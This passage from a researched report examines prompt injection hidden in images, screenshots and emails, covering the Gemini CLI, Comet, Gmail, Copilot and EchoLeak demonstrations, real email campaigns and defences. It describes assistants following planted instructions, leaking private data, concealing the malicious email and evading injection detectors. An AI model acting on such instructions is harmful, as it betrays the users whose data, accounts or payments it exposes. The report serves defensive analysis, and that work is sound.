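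These tests used complete products, with the image processing, filters and permissions their vendors had chosen. In most of the experiments above, the researchers had to build those parts themselves or leave them out.

Most of the people who ran the demonstrations work for companies that sell security services, and Brave, which tested Comet, makes a competing browser. Their accounts of what a product did are good evidence, especially where the product's maker confirmed them, but their remarks about how serious or widespread the problem is deserve more caution.

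### Pictures that changed on the way to Gemini

In an August 2025 test, Trail of Bits used a picture to extract data from a user's Google Calendar through Gemini CLI, a Google program for using Gemini by typing commands. The user submitted a picture that looked harmless at full size, but the model received a smaller version in which aliasing had made an instruction legible. Gemini CLI displayed no preview, so the user could not see the smaller version. Gemini followed the instruction and sent calendar data to the attacker's email address.

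A model can do this only if it has access to a calendar and can send email. The researchers had connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links apps, and had kept the connection's default configuration, which approved every tool action without asking the user. If Gemini CLI had asked first, the user might have wondered why a question about a picture required sending an email.

According to a brief account by the investor news site AllMind, Google acknowledged the research but did not think it showed a vulnerability in the product's default configuration. In Google's view, the risk arises when users switch off safeguards themselves.

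The two companies seem to mean different defaults. Trail of Bits means the default for the Zapier connection, which a user has to add. Google probably means Gemini CLI before a user adds such a connection. Both descriptions can be accurate, but someone who accepts the standard Zapier setup may not realise that it removes a safeguard. Google's argument also applies only to the leak, because the model would receive a different picture from the one the user saw, whatever the approval setting.

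#### The other products

The researchers also got image attacks to work on five other routes to a model:

- Gemini's website
- Gemini's programming interface, which developers use to build Gemini into their own software
- Vertex AI Studio, a Google site where developers try out models
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size picture while the model worked from a smaller version. This may be worse than having no preview, because it falsely reassures a careful user who checks the picture before asking about it.

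Trail of Bits describes a data leak only for Gemini CLI. In the summary of its talk at Black Hat Europe 2025, a security conference, it reports that hidden instructions triggered unauthorised tool actions across Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark, but it does not list those actions. The talk also covered other kinds of preprocessing, including dithering, which imitates missing shades with patterns of dots, and changes to audio.

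#### What the attack required

The team first had to work out how each product shrank images. They submitted test patterns, such as chessboards and concentric circles, and studied how the product distorted them. An attacker could do the same in advance on their own account. But a picture made for one product may fail after that product is updated, or on another product, as Lohn's hidden photographs did.

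Trail of Bits says that newer models require a fixed image size less often, but that the software around a model may still shrink pictures. It suspects that phones and other small devices are more exposed because they enforce fixed sizes more often. The only phone product it named was Google Assistant.

The team did not publish how many pictures it tried, how many of those worked, or how often a working picture worked when tried again. It also states that the problem extends far beyond the products it named, but gives no count.

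In the demonstration, Gemini CLI read a hidden instruction, carried it out and sent private data to an outsider. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, web agents often read hidden text but acted on it in 4% of cases or fewer. Both results can be true because a demonstration needs only one success, and the researchers who tested Gemini CLI could keep adjusting the picture until they had one.

### Faint text in a browser screenshot

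Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity, an AI search company. Its assistant lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an attack through this feature.

The test page contained an image with text in a colour that barely stood out from the background. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the words and passed them to the model without separating them from the user's question. The words were instructions to misuse the assistant's browser tools. Such an assistant acts with the user's access, so it may be able to open any email or bank account the user has logged in to. Chaikin and Sahib describe this danger in general terms and do not report how often the attack worked.

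These words were on the screen the whole time, unlike those in the pictures that Gemini received, so someone who looked closely enough could have found them.

The attack's success is a little surprising, because faint lettering made instructions much less effective against both Claude models in the cancer study by Clusmann and colleagues. A possible explanation is that Comet used a separate program to recognise text in screenshots. The program would have converted the faint letters into ordinary characters, so the model could not tell that they had been faint. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used such a program, but could not confirm it because Comet's code is not public. If they are right, the attack has more in common with invisible text in an email than with a hidden picture.

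Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025, gave notice the next day that it would publish, and published on 21 October. Chaikin and Sahib do not include a reply from Perplexity or mention a fix.

Fellou, another browser with an AI assistant, showed some resistance to hidden instructions in testing but obeyed visible ones. A product can thus filter out hidden text fairly well and still be open to prompt injection. Fellou sent a page's text to its model whenever the user asked it to open the page, so the attack worked without the user asking for a summary.

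### A false warning in Gmail summaries

0DIN is a platform that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI products. One of its contributors found a way to insert a false security warning into Gemini's summaries of Gmail messages. Figueroa (2025) made the method public on 10 July in *Phishing For Gemini*.

The recipient saw an ordinary email with blank space where the invisible text was. Gemini received that text along with the rest of the message. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini wrote one and added a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised, with a phone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment, which people and spam filters look for in suspicious messages.

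The attack does harm only if the recipient asks for a summary, believes the warning, calls the number and reveals something valuable to whoever answers. Figueroa rated the social impact as moderate because attackers could send such emails in bulk but would still depend on what recipients did. The demonstration shows that instructions can be hidden in an email, delivered and followed by the model, but not that anyone would fall for the warning.

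The hidden text was disguised as a message from an administrator, which Figueroa believes led Gemini to give it a higher priority. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models respond to text that imitates a trusted role. But Figueroa does not compare it with a version without the disguise, which might also have worked. The report also includes no tests to support its statement that the technique applies in Google's Docs, Slides and Drive.

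#### A second test, five days later

Kev Breen, a researcher at the security company Immersive, repeated the attack on 15 July. According to IT Brew's *In summary*, the attack still worked, but Gemini's answer began with a note that the email included a hidden warning in its signature.

A recipient who read that opening would have had good reason to distrust what followed. The attack therefore only partly succeeded, since Gemini repeated the attacker's words but also exposed them. Two tests are too few to explain the difference. Breen may have worded the email differently, Google may have changed something between the tests, or the model's answer may have varied by chance.

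The same article quotes Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who doubted that blocking particular tricks would help much. Xu suggested that an attacker could use grey letters instead of white ones, or put a visible command in a 20-page email.

#### Google's response

Google told IT Brew that it was constantly strengthening its defences and had not yet seen attackers use this kind of trick. It told Fox News that it was deploying updated safeguards. Google did not say in either statement that it had fixed this flaw. Figueroa also points out that researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and that this one worked despite the protections Google had introduced since.

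Google reacted differently to a related report in October 2025 about instructions written in invisible characters. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that the company did not intend to change Gemini. In both cases, the user cannot see the instructions that the model reads.

Google had limited these summaries to paying subscribers and users in the United States, but in June 2026 it began to offer them worldwide on free and paid accounts, according to eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gmail ‘AI Summaries’ to 1B+ Users Worldwide* (2026). A successful attack could therefore reach more people. It is unclear from Google's statements whether the 2025 attack would still work.

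### One assistant, three results

Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, compared three of the places where Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, can summarise an email: the Summarize button at the top of a message in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program.

The researchers first tried a short email with an obvious instruction at the end. All three versions of Copilot detected it and refused to summarise the message. The researchers then put the instruction in a longer email that resembled normal business mail, and the three versions responded differently from one another.

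| Where the user asked for the summary | Response to the longer email |
|---|---|
| Outlook, Summarize button | often a normal summary, sometimes with fragments of the attacker's text |
| Outlook, Copilot pane | usually ignored the instruction or refused, but obeyed in some mail programs |
| Teams | a normal summary followed by the attacker's text |

Permiso gives no counts, so its results can't be stated more precisely than "often" or "usually". The comparison still shows that a model's name is a poor guide to how a product will behave. A company that tested only the Summarize button with the short email would have concluded that Copilot was safe.

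Users are unlikely to know any of this. Permiso expects them to think of Copilot as a single product and to use whichever version gives them an answer. Someone whose request fails in Outlook might therefore try again in Teams, where the attack was more likely to work. This is a reasonable guess, but Permiso did not observe users.

#### From a false alert to a data leak

The researchers next had Copilot add a security alert to its summary, with a link for the user to click. The alert resembled the false warning in Gmail but looked like a notice from Microsoft.

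Copilot can search a user's files and chats as well as read the email it is given. In a further test, an instruction in the email led Copilot to look up recent Teams messages and put some of their content into a link's address. Clicking the link would send that content to the attacker's server as part of the page request.

Permiso reports that it observed Copilot placing internal information in the link, but inferred the theft that would follow a click. It warns that the outcome would depend on the user's permissions, the company's security software and how the mail program handles links. An attentive user might have noticed Copilot's statement that it was going to search the Teams messages.

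Permiso explains that styling can make the added text invisible and mentions that the Outlook pane sometimes followed hidden instructions, but it does not say for each test whether the recipient could have seen the text. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well Copilot handles hidden text in particular.

#### The repair

Permiso reported the problem to Microsoft on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Microsoft traced part of the cause to the way certain mail programs displayed content and handled links. By 17 February it had begun releasing fixes, and on 11 March it told Permiso it had finished. Both companies published the next day.

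Microsoft gave the flaw the number CVE-2026-26133, from an international list of known software vulnerabilities. In its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft confirmed that a malicious email could make Copilot present convincing phishing messages with links that led to a data leak or a malicious site. It rated the flaw's severity "Important".

The advisory lists 20 iPhone, Android and Mac apps that customers had to update, including Outlook, Teams, Word and Edge. The fix was available on 11 March, but it did not protect anyone still running an old version of one of these apps.

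There is no sign that criminals used the flaw before it was fixed. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation by 16 March, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026).

### EchoLeak

In the Copilot attack just described, no data leaves the company until the user clicks a link. Researchers at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, had already found a way to avoid the need for a click, in an attack they named EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account of it.

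The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of the assistant that answers questions using a company's own emails, chats and documents. Copilot first searches these for relevant passages, then adds the passages to the model's input. An outsider can add text to the material Copilot searches just by emailing an employee.

The employee did not need to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot about an ordinary work topic, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email together with confidential material. The email contained instructions for Copilot to put the most sensitive information it had into the address of an image, and not to mention the email. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker. The employee saw only Copilot's answer, which did not refer to the email.

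The instructions in the EchoLeak email were visible to anyone who opened it, so a filter that removes invisible text would not have stopped the attack. They were worded as if the recipient was supposed to carry them out, and they never mentioned an AI. Ravia reports that this was enough to get past Microsoft's detector for prompt injection. Some of the winning entries in the LLMail-Inject contest also escaped notice because they looked like normal correspondence.

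#### How little the victim had to do

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim does not have to click a link or open an attachment. The victim still has to use Copilot, and Copilot has to retrieve the attacker's email from among everything else in the mailbox. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but does not say for what share of questions.

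The attack would also have failed if any one of several protections had held. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attacker had to get past the detector and then the software that removes external links, among other protections. Google, for example, states that this route does not work against Gemini because Gemini's interface does not load external images. That prevents the automatic leak, but a model could still obey the email in some other way.

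#### Microsoft's response

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers published their findings on 11 June. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own systems, so customers did not have to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

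Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Outsiders can do little to check this, because an attack that leaves no trace in Copilot's answers is hard for victims to discover, and Microsoft holds most of the records that could reveal one.

### Do people trust a summary more than an email?

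The false warnings in Gmail and Copilot do no harm unless somebody believes them. Permiso argues that people will, because they have learned to distrust emails but not the panel where an assistant displays its summary. Andi Ahmeti, who discovered the Copilot flaw, made the same argument in an interview for *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026). Ahmeti thought the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the attacker's text became when it appeared inside the assistant.

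Permiso did not measure this, so it is more an argument than a finding. Measuring it would have required showing the same warning to some people in an email and to others in a summary, then comparing how many in each group believed it. The argument may still be right, and studies of summaries in other settings give some idea of how likely that is.

#### What people say they trust

When asked, people have tended to prefer human work. In a survey in *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020), participants were asked which summary they would trust more, and they chose one written by a person significantly more often than one generated by a machine. But the survey predates ChatGPT and the assistants now built into mail programs, and people do not always act on the preferences they state.

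#### What changes their minds

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, measured what people did as well as what they said. They asked 278 people in the United States to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants first saw Amazon's description of a product, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. After each step they rated the product on a five-point scale.

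The researchers took Amazon's real summaries and reversed their judgements where needed, so that each product had both a positive and a negative summary. For each product, they also selected one set of reviews with high ratings and another with low ratings. In some cases the summary therefore contradicted the reviews, as a hijacked summary may contradict the email it describes.

The researchers had predicted that participants would side with the AI summary when it conflicted with the reviews, but the reviews shifted attitudes by about 0.7 points more than the summary did. After participants read a summary that conflicted with the reviews, 46% of their ratings stayed the same, compared with 23% after they read the conflicting reviews.

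This counts against the broad claim that people trust a summary more than the text behind it, but other results from the experiment fit Permiso's argument better. Calculations from the researchers' statistical model show that the order of the two sources made a large difference.

| AI summary | Shift towards it when seen before the reviews | Shift towards it when seen after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
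| Negative | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Outlook's Summarize button puts its summary above the message, so users are likely to read the summary first. A security alert is also bad news, and in this experiment an unfavourable summary that came first had by far the largest effect. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had influenced them more. People may therefore underestimate how much a summary affects them, so asking whether they trust it could give a misleading answer.

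#### Trust in AI varies

Another experiment suggests that the effect depends on how much the reader trusts AI. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries stressing the benefits of something shifted opinions among participants whose trust in AI was above a certain level, compared with a control group. Summaries stressing harms similarly affected what participants with more trust intended to do and which policies they supported. An average over all users could therefore hide a group that is much easier to deceive.

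#### Why these studies do not settle the question

The shopping experiment, which used opinions about a dog leash, differs greatly from an email summary that warns of a stolen password. Its participants always saw the reviews as well as the summary, and the reviews could correct a false impression. People who ask for a summary of an email often want to avoid reading it. Even those who read it may find nothing that contradicts the warning, because an email about a meeting, for example, would not normally mention the recipient's password.

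A false alert in Copilot or Gmail also differs in its source, because it appears to come from Microsoft or Google, which send real security alerts. People who believe it may be trusting the company more than the summary. Shopping and search experiments cannot separate these two kinds of trust.

Some studies come closer to this situation but lack an essential part of it. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) examined whether 15 people could recognise bad security advice. They received advice from a good chatbot and from a malicious one, which they had been told was a new product to test. The sample was too small for a reliable rate, and the study did not compare the chatbot with an email. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), participants judged whether emails were malicious, and only one group saw an AI agent's verdict.

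A similar random assignment could test Permiso's claim. One group would see a false alert in the email, a second would see it in the assistant's summary, and the researchers would record how many people in each group clicked. A third group could see the alert in a summary without the vendor's name or design, to show how much of the effect comes from trust in the company. Without such a test, the claim is plausible but unproven, and the best related experiment supports only part of it.

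### What one success can show

A single successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible, however many other attempts fail. EchoLeak showed that data could leak from Copilot, as it was in early 2025, despite its detector, link filter and browser rules. Before that, a company could argue that these defenses would together prevent a leak, even if each had weaknesses.

A single success is even weaker evidence of how often an attack works than Gibney's ten runs were. An attack that works only 5% of the time can still succeed on the first attempt. Researchers usually try many versions and publish the ones that worked, and readers cannot calculate a success rate without the number of failures.

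A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who sends email in bulk. If 100,000 recipients asked for a summary of an email and the false warning appeared in 1% of the summaries, 1,000 people would see it. An attack on one person would probably fail at that rate unless the attacker could try repeatedly.

Demonstrations also go out of date, so one from 2025 cannot establish that a product is still vulnerable. Microsoft completed a repair in both of its cases, but a repair can block the published email and still let through a reworded one. The only way to find out is to repeat the attack on the current version, with variations, as Breen did on a small scale with Gemini.

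## Hidden instructions found in real email

Researchers staged the attacks on Copilot and Gemini described above. Companies that filter email are best placed to find out whether criminals send similar messages, because their software examines the stored form of each email, including text the recipient never sees.

A filter usually examines an email before an assistant does, so the company that runs the filter can find a hidden instruction without learning whether an assistant received it, followed it or did any harm.

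### A search for AI attacks that found spam

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a search of real email for Unicode tag characters, which are invisible copies of ordinary letters. Hiding text in these characters is commonly called "ASCII smuggling". The researchers were working on prompt injection protection for Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email security product, and expected to find hidden instructions by searching for the characters.

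The researchers first searched for any email that contained a tag character, but this kept turning up the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which use tag characters. After they excluded these emoji, most of the remaining matches were still harmless. Some came from other companies' security products and from mailbox providers, and others from security or AI researchers who were testing or forwarding text with tag characters.

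In February 2026 the number of hits jumped.

| Date in 2026 | Messages flagged per day |
|---|---|
| Sunday 8 February | about 21,000 |
| Monday 9 February | over 1.3 million |
| Wednesday 11 February | over 2.3 million |
| Thursday 26 February | 2.37 million, the highest |
| Late March, weekdays | about 80% below the early level |
| After 15 May | low, with occasional small spikes |

About 96% of the flagged messages fitted the pattern of a single campaign offering business loans and credit lines. Its senders used hundreds of disposable domains with names made from words such as "capital" and "boost", and sent the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service. They sent very little at weekends.

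When the researchers read a sample of the messages, they found no instructions to an AI. The senders had put an invisible tag character in the middle of words such as "funding". The recipient sees the normal word, but a filter that searches for that exact string does not find it. The extra character can also change how a machine-learning filter divides the word into tokens. Microsoft suspects this second effect was more useful to the senders, because modern spam filters increasingly depend on machine learning.

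The trick seems to have helped the senders little. Microsoft's other filters, such as checks on the reputation of senders and links, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. Microsoft does not say what happened to the rest, which could have been as many as 24,000 messages on the busiest day. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own moderation system produced the same results with and without invisible characters.

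The security company Fortra had described the wider operation in September 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026). The operation targeted people applying for US small-business loans and collected detailed information about their finances. It began before its senders adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them, so the rise and fall in Microsoft's count mostly reflects one group's change of tactics.

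### Why invisible characters are a poor measure

There were more than two million hits on some days, but Microsoft's sample contained no attacks on AI. The hits had at least four other explanations: flags, traces of other software, researchers' tests and spam.

Microsoft does not give the size of its sample, so a small number of the flagged messages may have contained real instructions. If 1% of them had, a random sample of 300 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of those messages. A 1% rate is unlikely within the loan campaign, whose messages closely resembled one another, but the sample is weaker evidence about the other 4% of flagged messages.

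It would be better to count how many tag characters occur in a row. The loan campaign inserted them one at a time, and each of the three flags contains six, but a hidden sentence needs dozens. Software can also decode the characters to check what they spell.

The same search for tag characters can greatly overcount one kind of attack and still miss most others. It cannot find instructions hidden by styling, HTML comments or zero-width characters, and it would not have found the EchoLeak email, whose instructions were in plain view.

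### Hidden text written for filters

Cisco Talos found that criminals also hide ordinary words and sentences to mislead email filters. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security described two examples that the company's filter had caught. A fake cloud-storage warning contained hidden text copied from a real Adidas newsletter, and a fake health-insurance announcement contained a hidden passage from a romance novel. The senders presumably hoped that an AI filter would mistake the whole message for a newsletter or a story.

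Wescott told IT Brew that Sublime had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in one week but had not seen the method work. Barracuda, another email security company, found more than a million phishing emails with harmless hidden text, according to *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database.

Bertiger and Wescott call this hidden filler "indirect prompt injection", although it contains no instructions. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls prompt injection "direct" when it makes an assistant act and "indirect" when it makes a security system misjudge an email. Sublime's figures for prompt injection therefore include many messages that other researchers would leave out.

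Some hidden text does contain instructions for email filters. An email sent on 6 September 2025 posed as an invoice from Booking.com and contained a hidden instruction to classify it as harmless, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. In another 2025 case, a researcher found what looked like an AI prompt in a Gmail phishing email, but told TechNadu that it might also be meaningless filler or a deliberate false trail (*Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*).

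Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a more elaborate attempt, a phishing email with a fake shared document and text that imitated a browser's technical data and an AI's description of its own behaviour. The text resembles the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested. Scholten and Filar believe it was meant to distract an AI scanner from the phishing link, but also suggest other purposes, such as marking the email for tracking. Sublime's AI analyst flagged the email as malicious.

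They call the text hidden, but the source they published sets it in small grey letters below a long blank space. A recipient who scrolled far enough might have been able to read it.

Scholten and Filar report that by June 2026, almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing in real email was an attempt to mislead AI security tools. A filter misled this way may let a dangerous email through, but these attempts are not evidence that criminals were trying to control the assistants people use to read their mail.

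### Hidden text written for assistants

Two reports from October 2026 describe emails that do seem to address such assistants.

#### Barracuda's phishing campaign

Barracuda published its findings on 7 October. The sample email described in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) looked like internal correspondence, with the same address for sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation.

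The email targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. It had a password-protected attachment, which filters often cannot look inside, and gave the password in the message. The attachment led to malware or the theft of login details. The email also contained a hidden instruction that could make an assistant describe it as genuine or urgent, so that a recipient who had overlooked the email might go back and open it.

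Barracuda did not say how many such emails it found. It said the hidden instructions could affect an assistant, but Mascellino mentions no assistant that followed them.

In another of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice email was meant to make a summarising assistant add an urgent task to change a supplier's bank details. Anyone who did so would send the next payment to the attacker. Mascellino reports no payment in this case either.

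#### The invoice fraud that Sublime saw

Sublime observed the second case on 22 October and published a report on it four days later. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the case in detail. The emails went mainly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. They contained invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity company, and appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's own company. A fake earlier conversation and a 10% discount that was about to expire made the request look genuine and urgent.

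All of this is normal for invoice fraud. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a similar campaign that tried to persuade accounts staff directly. It sent more than a million emails in the names of chief executives, with fabricated conversations and requests for nearly $50,000.

The emails that Sublime saw also contained an instruction for an assistant with mailbox access to forward the email and its invoice, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. An employee there might have trusted an invoice that came from the financial controller. A rule against sending data to outsiders would not have stopped the message, because it would have stayed inside the company. The plan could work only if the address existed, and Trent does not say whether it did at any of the targeted companies.

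The attacker hid the instruction twice, with invisible styling and with tag characters. Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent does not report that any model forwarded the email, or say whether the tested models could.

The second layer of hiding may have made the attack less likely to succeed, because the models in Graves' experiment almost never followed instructions written in tag characters when they had no hint and could not run code.

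#### Hidden advertising

Some companies also use hidden instructions to promote themselves. Microsoft found them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open an assistant with a prompt the company has written in advance. Along with a request for a summary, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

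These prompts reach the assistant only when the user clicks a link, not through the text of an email. They still show that hidden instructions to assistants are already in commercial use.

### Whether any of the attacks worked

The table shows what is known about the four steps in the cases where the text contained instructions and the accounts are detailed enough to judge.

| Case | Concealment | Delivery | Compliance | Consequence |
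|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholten and Filar's phishing email | partial, if the recipient scrolled down | reached Sublime's AI analyst | no, the analyst flagged the email | none reported |
| Barracuda's campaign, from Mascellino | hidden text | passed some filters, but no assistant is known to have read it | described only as possible | none reported |
| Sublime's invoice fraud, from Trent | invisible styling and characters | some models in Sublime's test could read it | no forwarding reported | none reported |

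None of the three accounts describes an assistant that obeyed a criminal's email or a victim who lost money as a result. Two other sources mention victims but give no details that anyone could check.

In *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler l'IA d'entreprise*, an article for the security company Darktrace, Addison (2026) writes that prompt injection has had only a handful of documented victims so far, but does not name them or say what they lost. The article's two examples, HashJack and ShadowLeak, are attack methods, and only ShadowLeak used email. OpenAI has since fixed the ChatGPT flaw that ShadowLeak exploited.

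The other source, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), concerns websites and cites research by the security company Zscaler on two active campaigns. According to the entry, hidden instructions on malicious sites made AI agents send unauthorised payments, and users lost money. But the summary is AI-generated and gives no amounts, so it is weak evidence of a loss until someone checks it against Zscaler's findings. If the summary is accurate, criminals have already completed all four steps on the web.

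The lack of confirmed victims in email is only modest evidence that these attacks fail. A company whose assistant forwarded a fake invoice might not notice, or might not tell anyone. Investigators could also struggle to find the cause of a loss, because the emails that Sublime saw were designed to fool both the financial controller and the assistant, and a payment would not show which had been deceived.

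### No altered pictures

None of these reports describes a picture that shows different words after software shrinks it. Barracuda listed the four hiding methods it saw most often in such attacks, all of which hide text: HTML comments, invisible styling, encoded data and zero-width characters.

Criminals may be using such pictures undetected, because most of these companies were looking for suspicious text. To find the pictures, a filter would have to shrink each image the way a particular assistant does, read the result, and repeat this for every product and size being checked.

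Attacks that exploit image shrinking are probably rare in real email, partly because hiding ordinary text in the message takes much less work. Trail of Bits had to study how each product shrank images before it could attack that product. A criminal who hides text in an email doesn't need to know how the assistant handles images.

### How common such emails are

The reports can't be used to estimate how common these emails are, because none of them gives both the number of emails that contain an instruction for an assistant and the number of emails the company examined.

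| Source | What it reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | up to 2.37 million messages a day with tag characters | the size of the sample that researchers read |
| Mascellino, on Barracuda | one campaign | the number of emails, and the total examined |
| Trent, on Sublime | one campaign | the number of emails, and the total examined |
| Bertiger and Wescott | less than 1% take the form seen in headlines | what the 1% is a share of |
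| Addison | a 90% rise in customers with possible signs of prompt injection | the number at the start |

Darktrace reported a 90% rise in customers whose mail contained suspicious text between late 2025, when it began to monitor such signs, and May 2026. That could be an increase from 10 customers to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. A spammer's filler or a researcher's test might also have contributed to the figure, and Addison acknowledges that the company cannot always establish what a particular case was.

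The companies could probably supply the missing totals. Barracuda analysed more than 3.1 billion emails from January 2026 for its yearly threat report, according to ITdaily's *AI and phishing-as-a-service drive email attacks upward in 2026*. Khodayari and colleagues published both numbers for their search of the web.

Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, or about 92 million a day, according to the email company Paubox. On its busiest day, the loan campaign amounted to less than 3% of that daily average, and it contained no known instructions to an AI. If emails with instructions for AI assistants were anywhere near as common as ordinary phishing, these companies would have far more than a few examples to show.

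Microsoft, Barracuda, Sublime and Darktrace all sell email security, and three of them present their findings alongside a product meant to stop prompt injection. Because they have a reason to make the threat look large, their more modest statements are more convincing. Microsoft reported that its most dramatic signal was spam, Darktrace wrote of a handful of victims, and Bertiger and Wescott described attacks on assistants that manage a mailbox as mostly proof of concept. Microsoft's figure of over 99% deserves less trust than its finding about the spam, because the figure also helps advertise the company's filters.

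In May 2026, five months before Sublime saw the invoice fraud, Bertiger and Wescott expected such attacks to stay rare until assistants that manage a mailbox became common, since a criminal gains nothing from an instruction that no assistant reads. The October cases are consistent with the start of such a change, but two campaigns of unknown size are too few to establish a trend.

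## Defences and how they have performed

A hidden instruction does harm only if it gets through all four steps, so a defence needs to block only one. Developers can make what the user sees match what the model reads, or reject any image or email where the two differ. They can also make the model less likely to follow hidden instructions, or limit what it can do if it follows one.

### Making the two versions match

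#### Images

Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a service rejects every picture that is too large for the model, it never makes a smaller copy in which new words could appear.

Rejecting oversized images instead of shrinking them automatically is inconvenient for users. A 4000-pixel phone photo exceeds Claude's limit, so users would often get an error message and have to shrink the photo themselves. Their own software might reveal the same hidden words, but they could open the smaller file and check it before sending it. A model that accepts full-size photos, as GPT-6 Astra does by default, avoids the error message but uses more tokens.

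Trail of Bits recommends that products that have to shrink images always show the user a preview of what the model receives, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. The preview has to show the final version, which is difficult when an app shrinks a picture and the provider shrinks it again. Google publishes token limits for Gemini but not the matching sizes in pixels, so outside developers cannot produce an exact preview. Google could solve this by sending the shrunken picture back to the app. A preview also takes up the user's time, and it doesn't help when an agent opens pictures with nobody watching.

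Switching to a safer resampling method would be less demanding, but Trail of Bits advises against relying on it because attacks are not limited to the three most common methods. Zhao and colleagues made pictures whose hidden text was about as readable after area averaging as after other methods, which supports this advice.

#### Emails

Gibney recommends extracting the text that the user sees and passing only that to the model. This would have kept the false invoice amount out of the summaries in Gibney's test, but Gibney did not test any defences.

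Removing hidden text requires working out what is visible, and it also removes legitimate hidden text, such as picture descriptions. Some hidden instructions are meant as traps for careless readers. Murray found a research paper with a hidden instruction asking any AI reviewer to include a certain phrase, so that the authors could tell whether a reviewer had used a language model. A conference that removed all hidden text from submissions would disable such traps too.

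Removing invisible characters is much simpler, because software can recognise them by their character codes without displaying the email. A few flag emoji need tag characters, so a developer can make an exception for valid flags. Deleting only long runs of zero-width characters preserves most of their legitimate uses. Removing invisible characters does not affect text hidden by styling.

### Detecting a mismatch

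A detector rejects suspicious images and emails and leaves the rest unchanged. It has to catch most attacks without rejecting many harmless items. Because attacks are rare, even a detector that wrongly rejects only a small share of harmless items can reject more of them than attacks.

#### Early defences for images

The filters that Quiring and colleagues designed in 2020 clean an image instead of rejecting it. They replace the pixels that the shrinking software will use with values calculated from the surrounding pixels, which destroys most of a hidden picture.

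Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, objected that this lowers the quality of every image, including harmless ones. They also pointed out that switching to a safer resampling method can cause compatibility problems with existing software, and that small traces of the hidden picture can remain. They therefore built a detector that combines three tests:

- It shrinks the image, enlarges the result and compares it with the original. A harmless picture stays similar, while the picture of a sheep turns into a wolf.
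- It replaces each small block of pixels with the darkest pixel in the block, which tends to bring out a hidden picture, and again compares the result with the original.
- It breaks the image down into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform, and looks for traces of the altered pixels.

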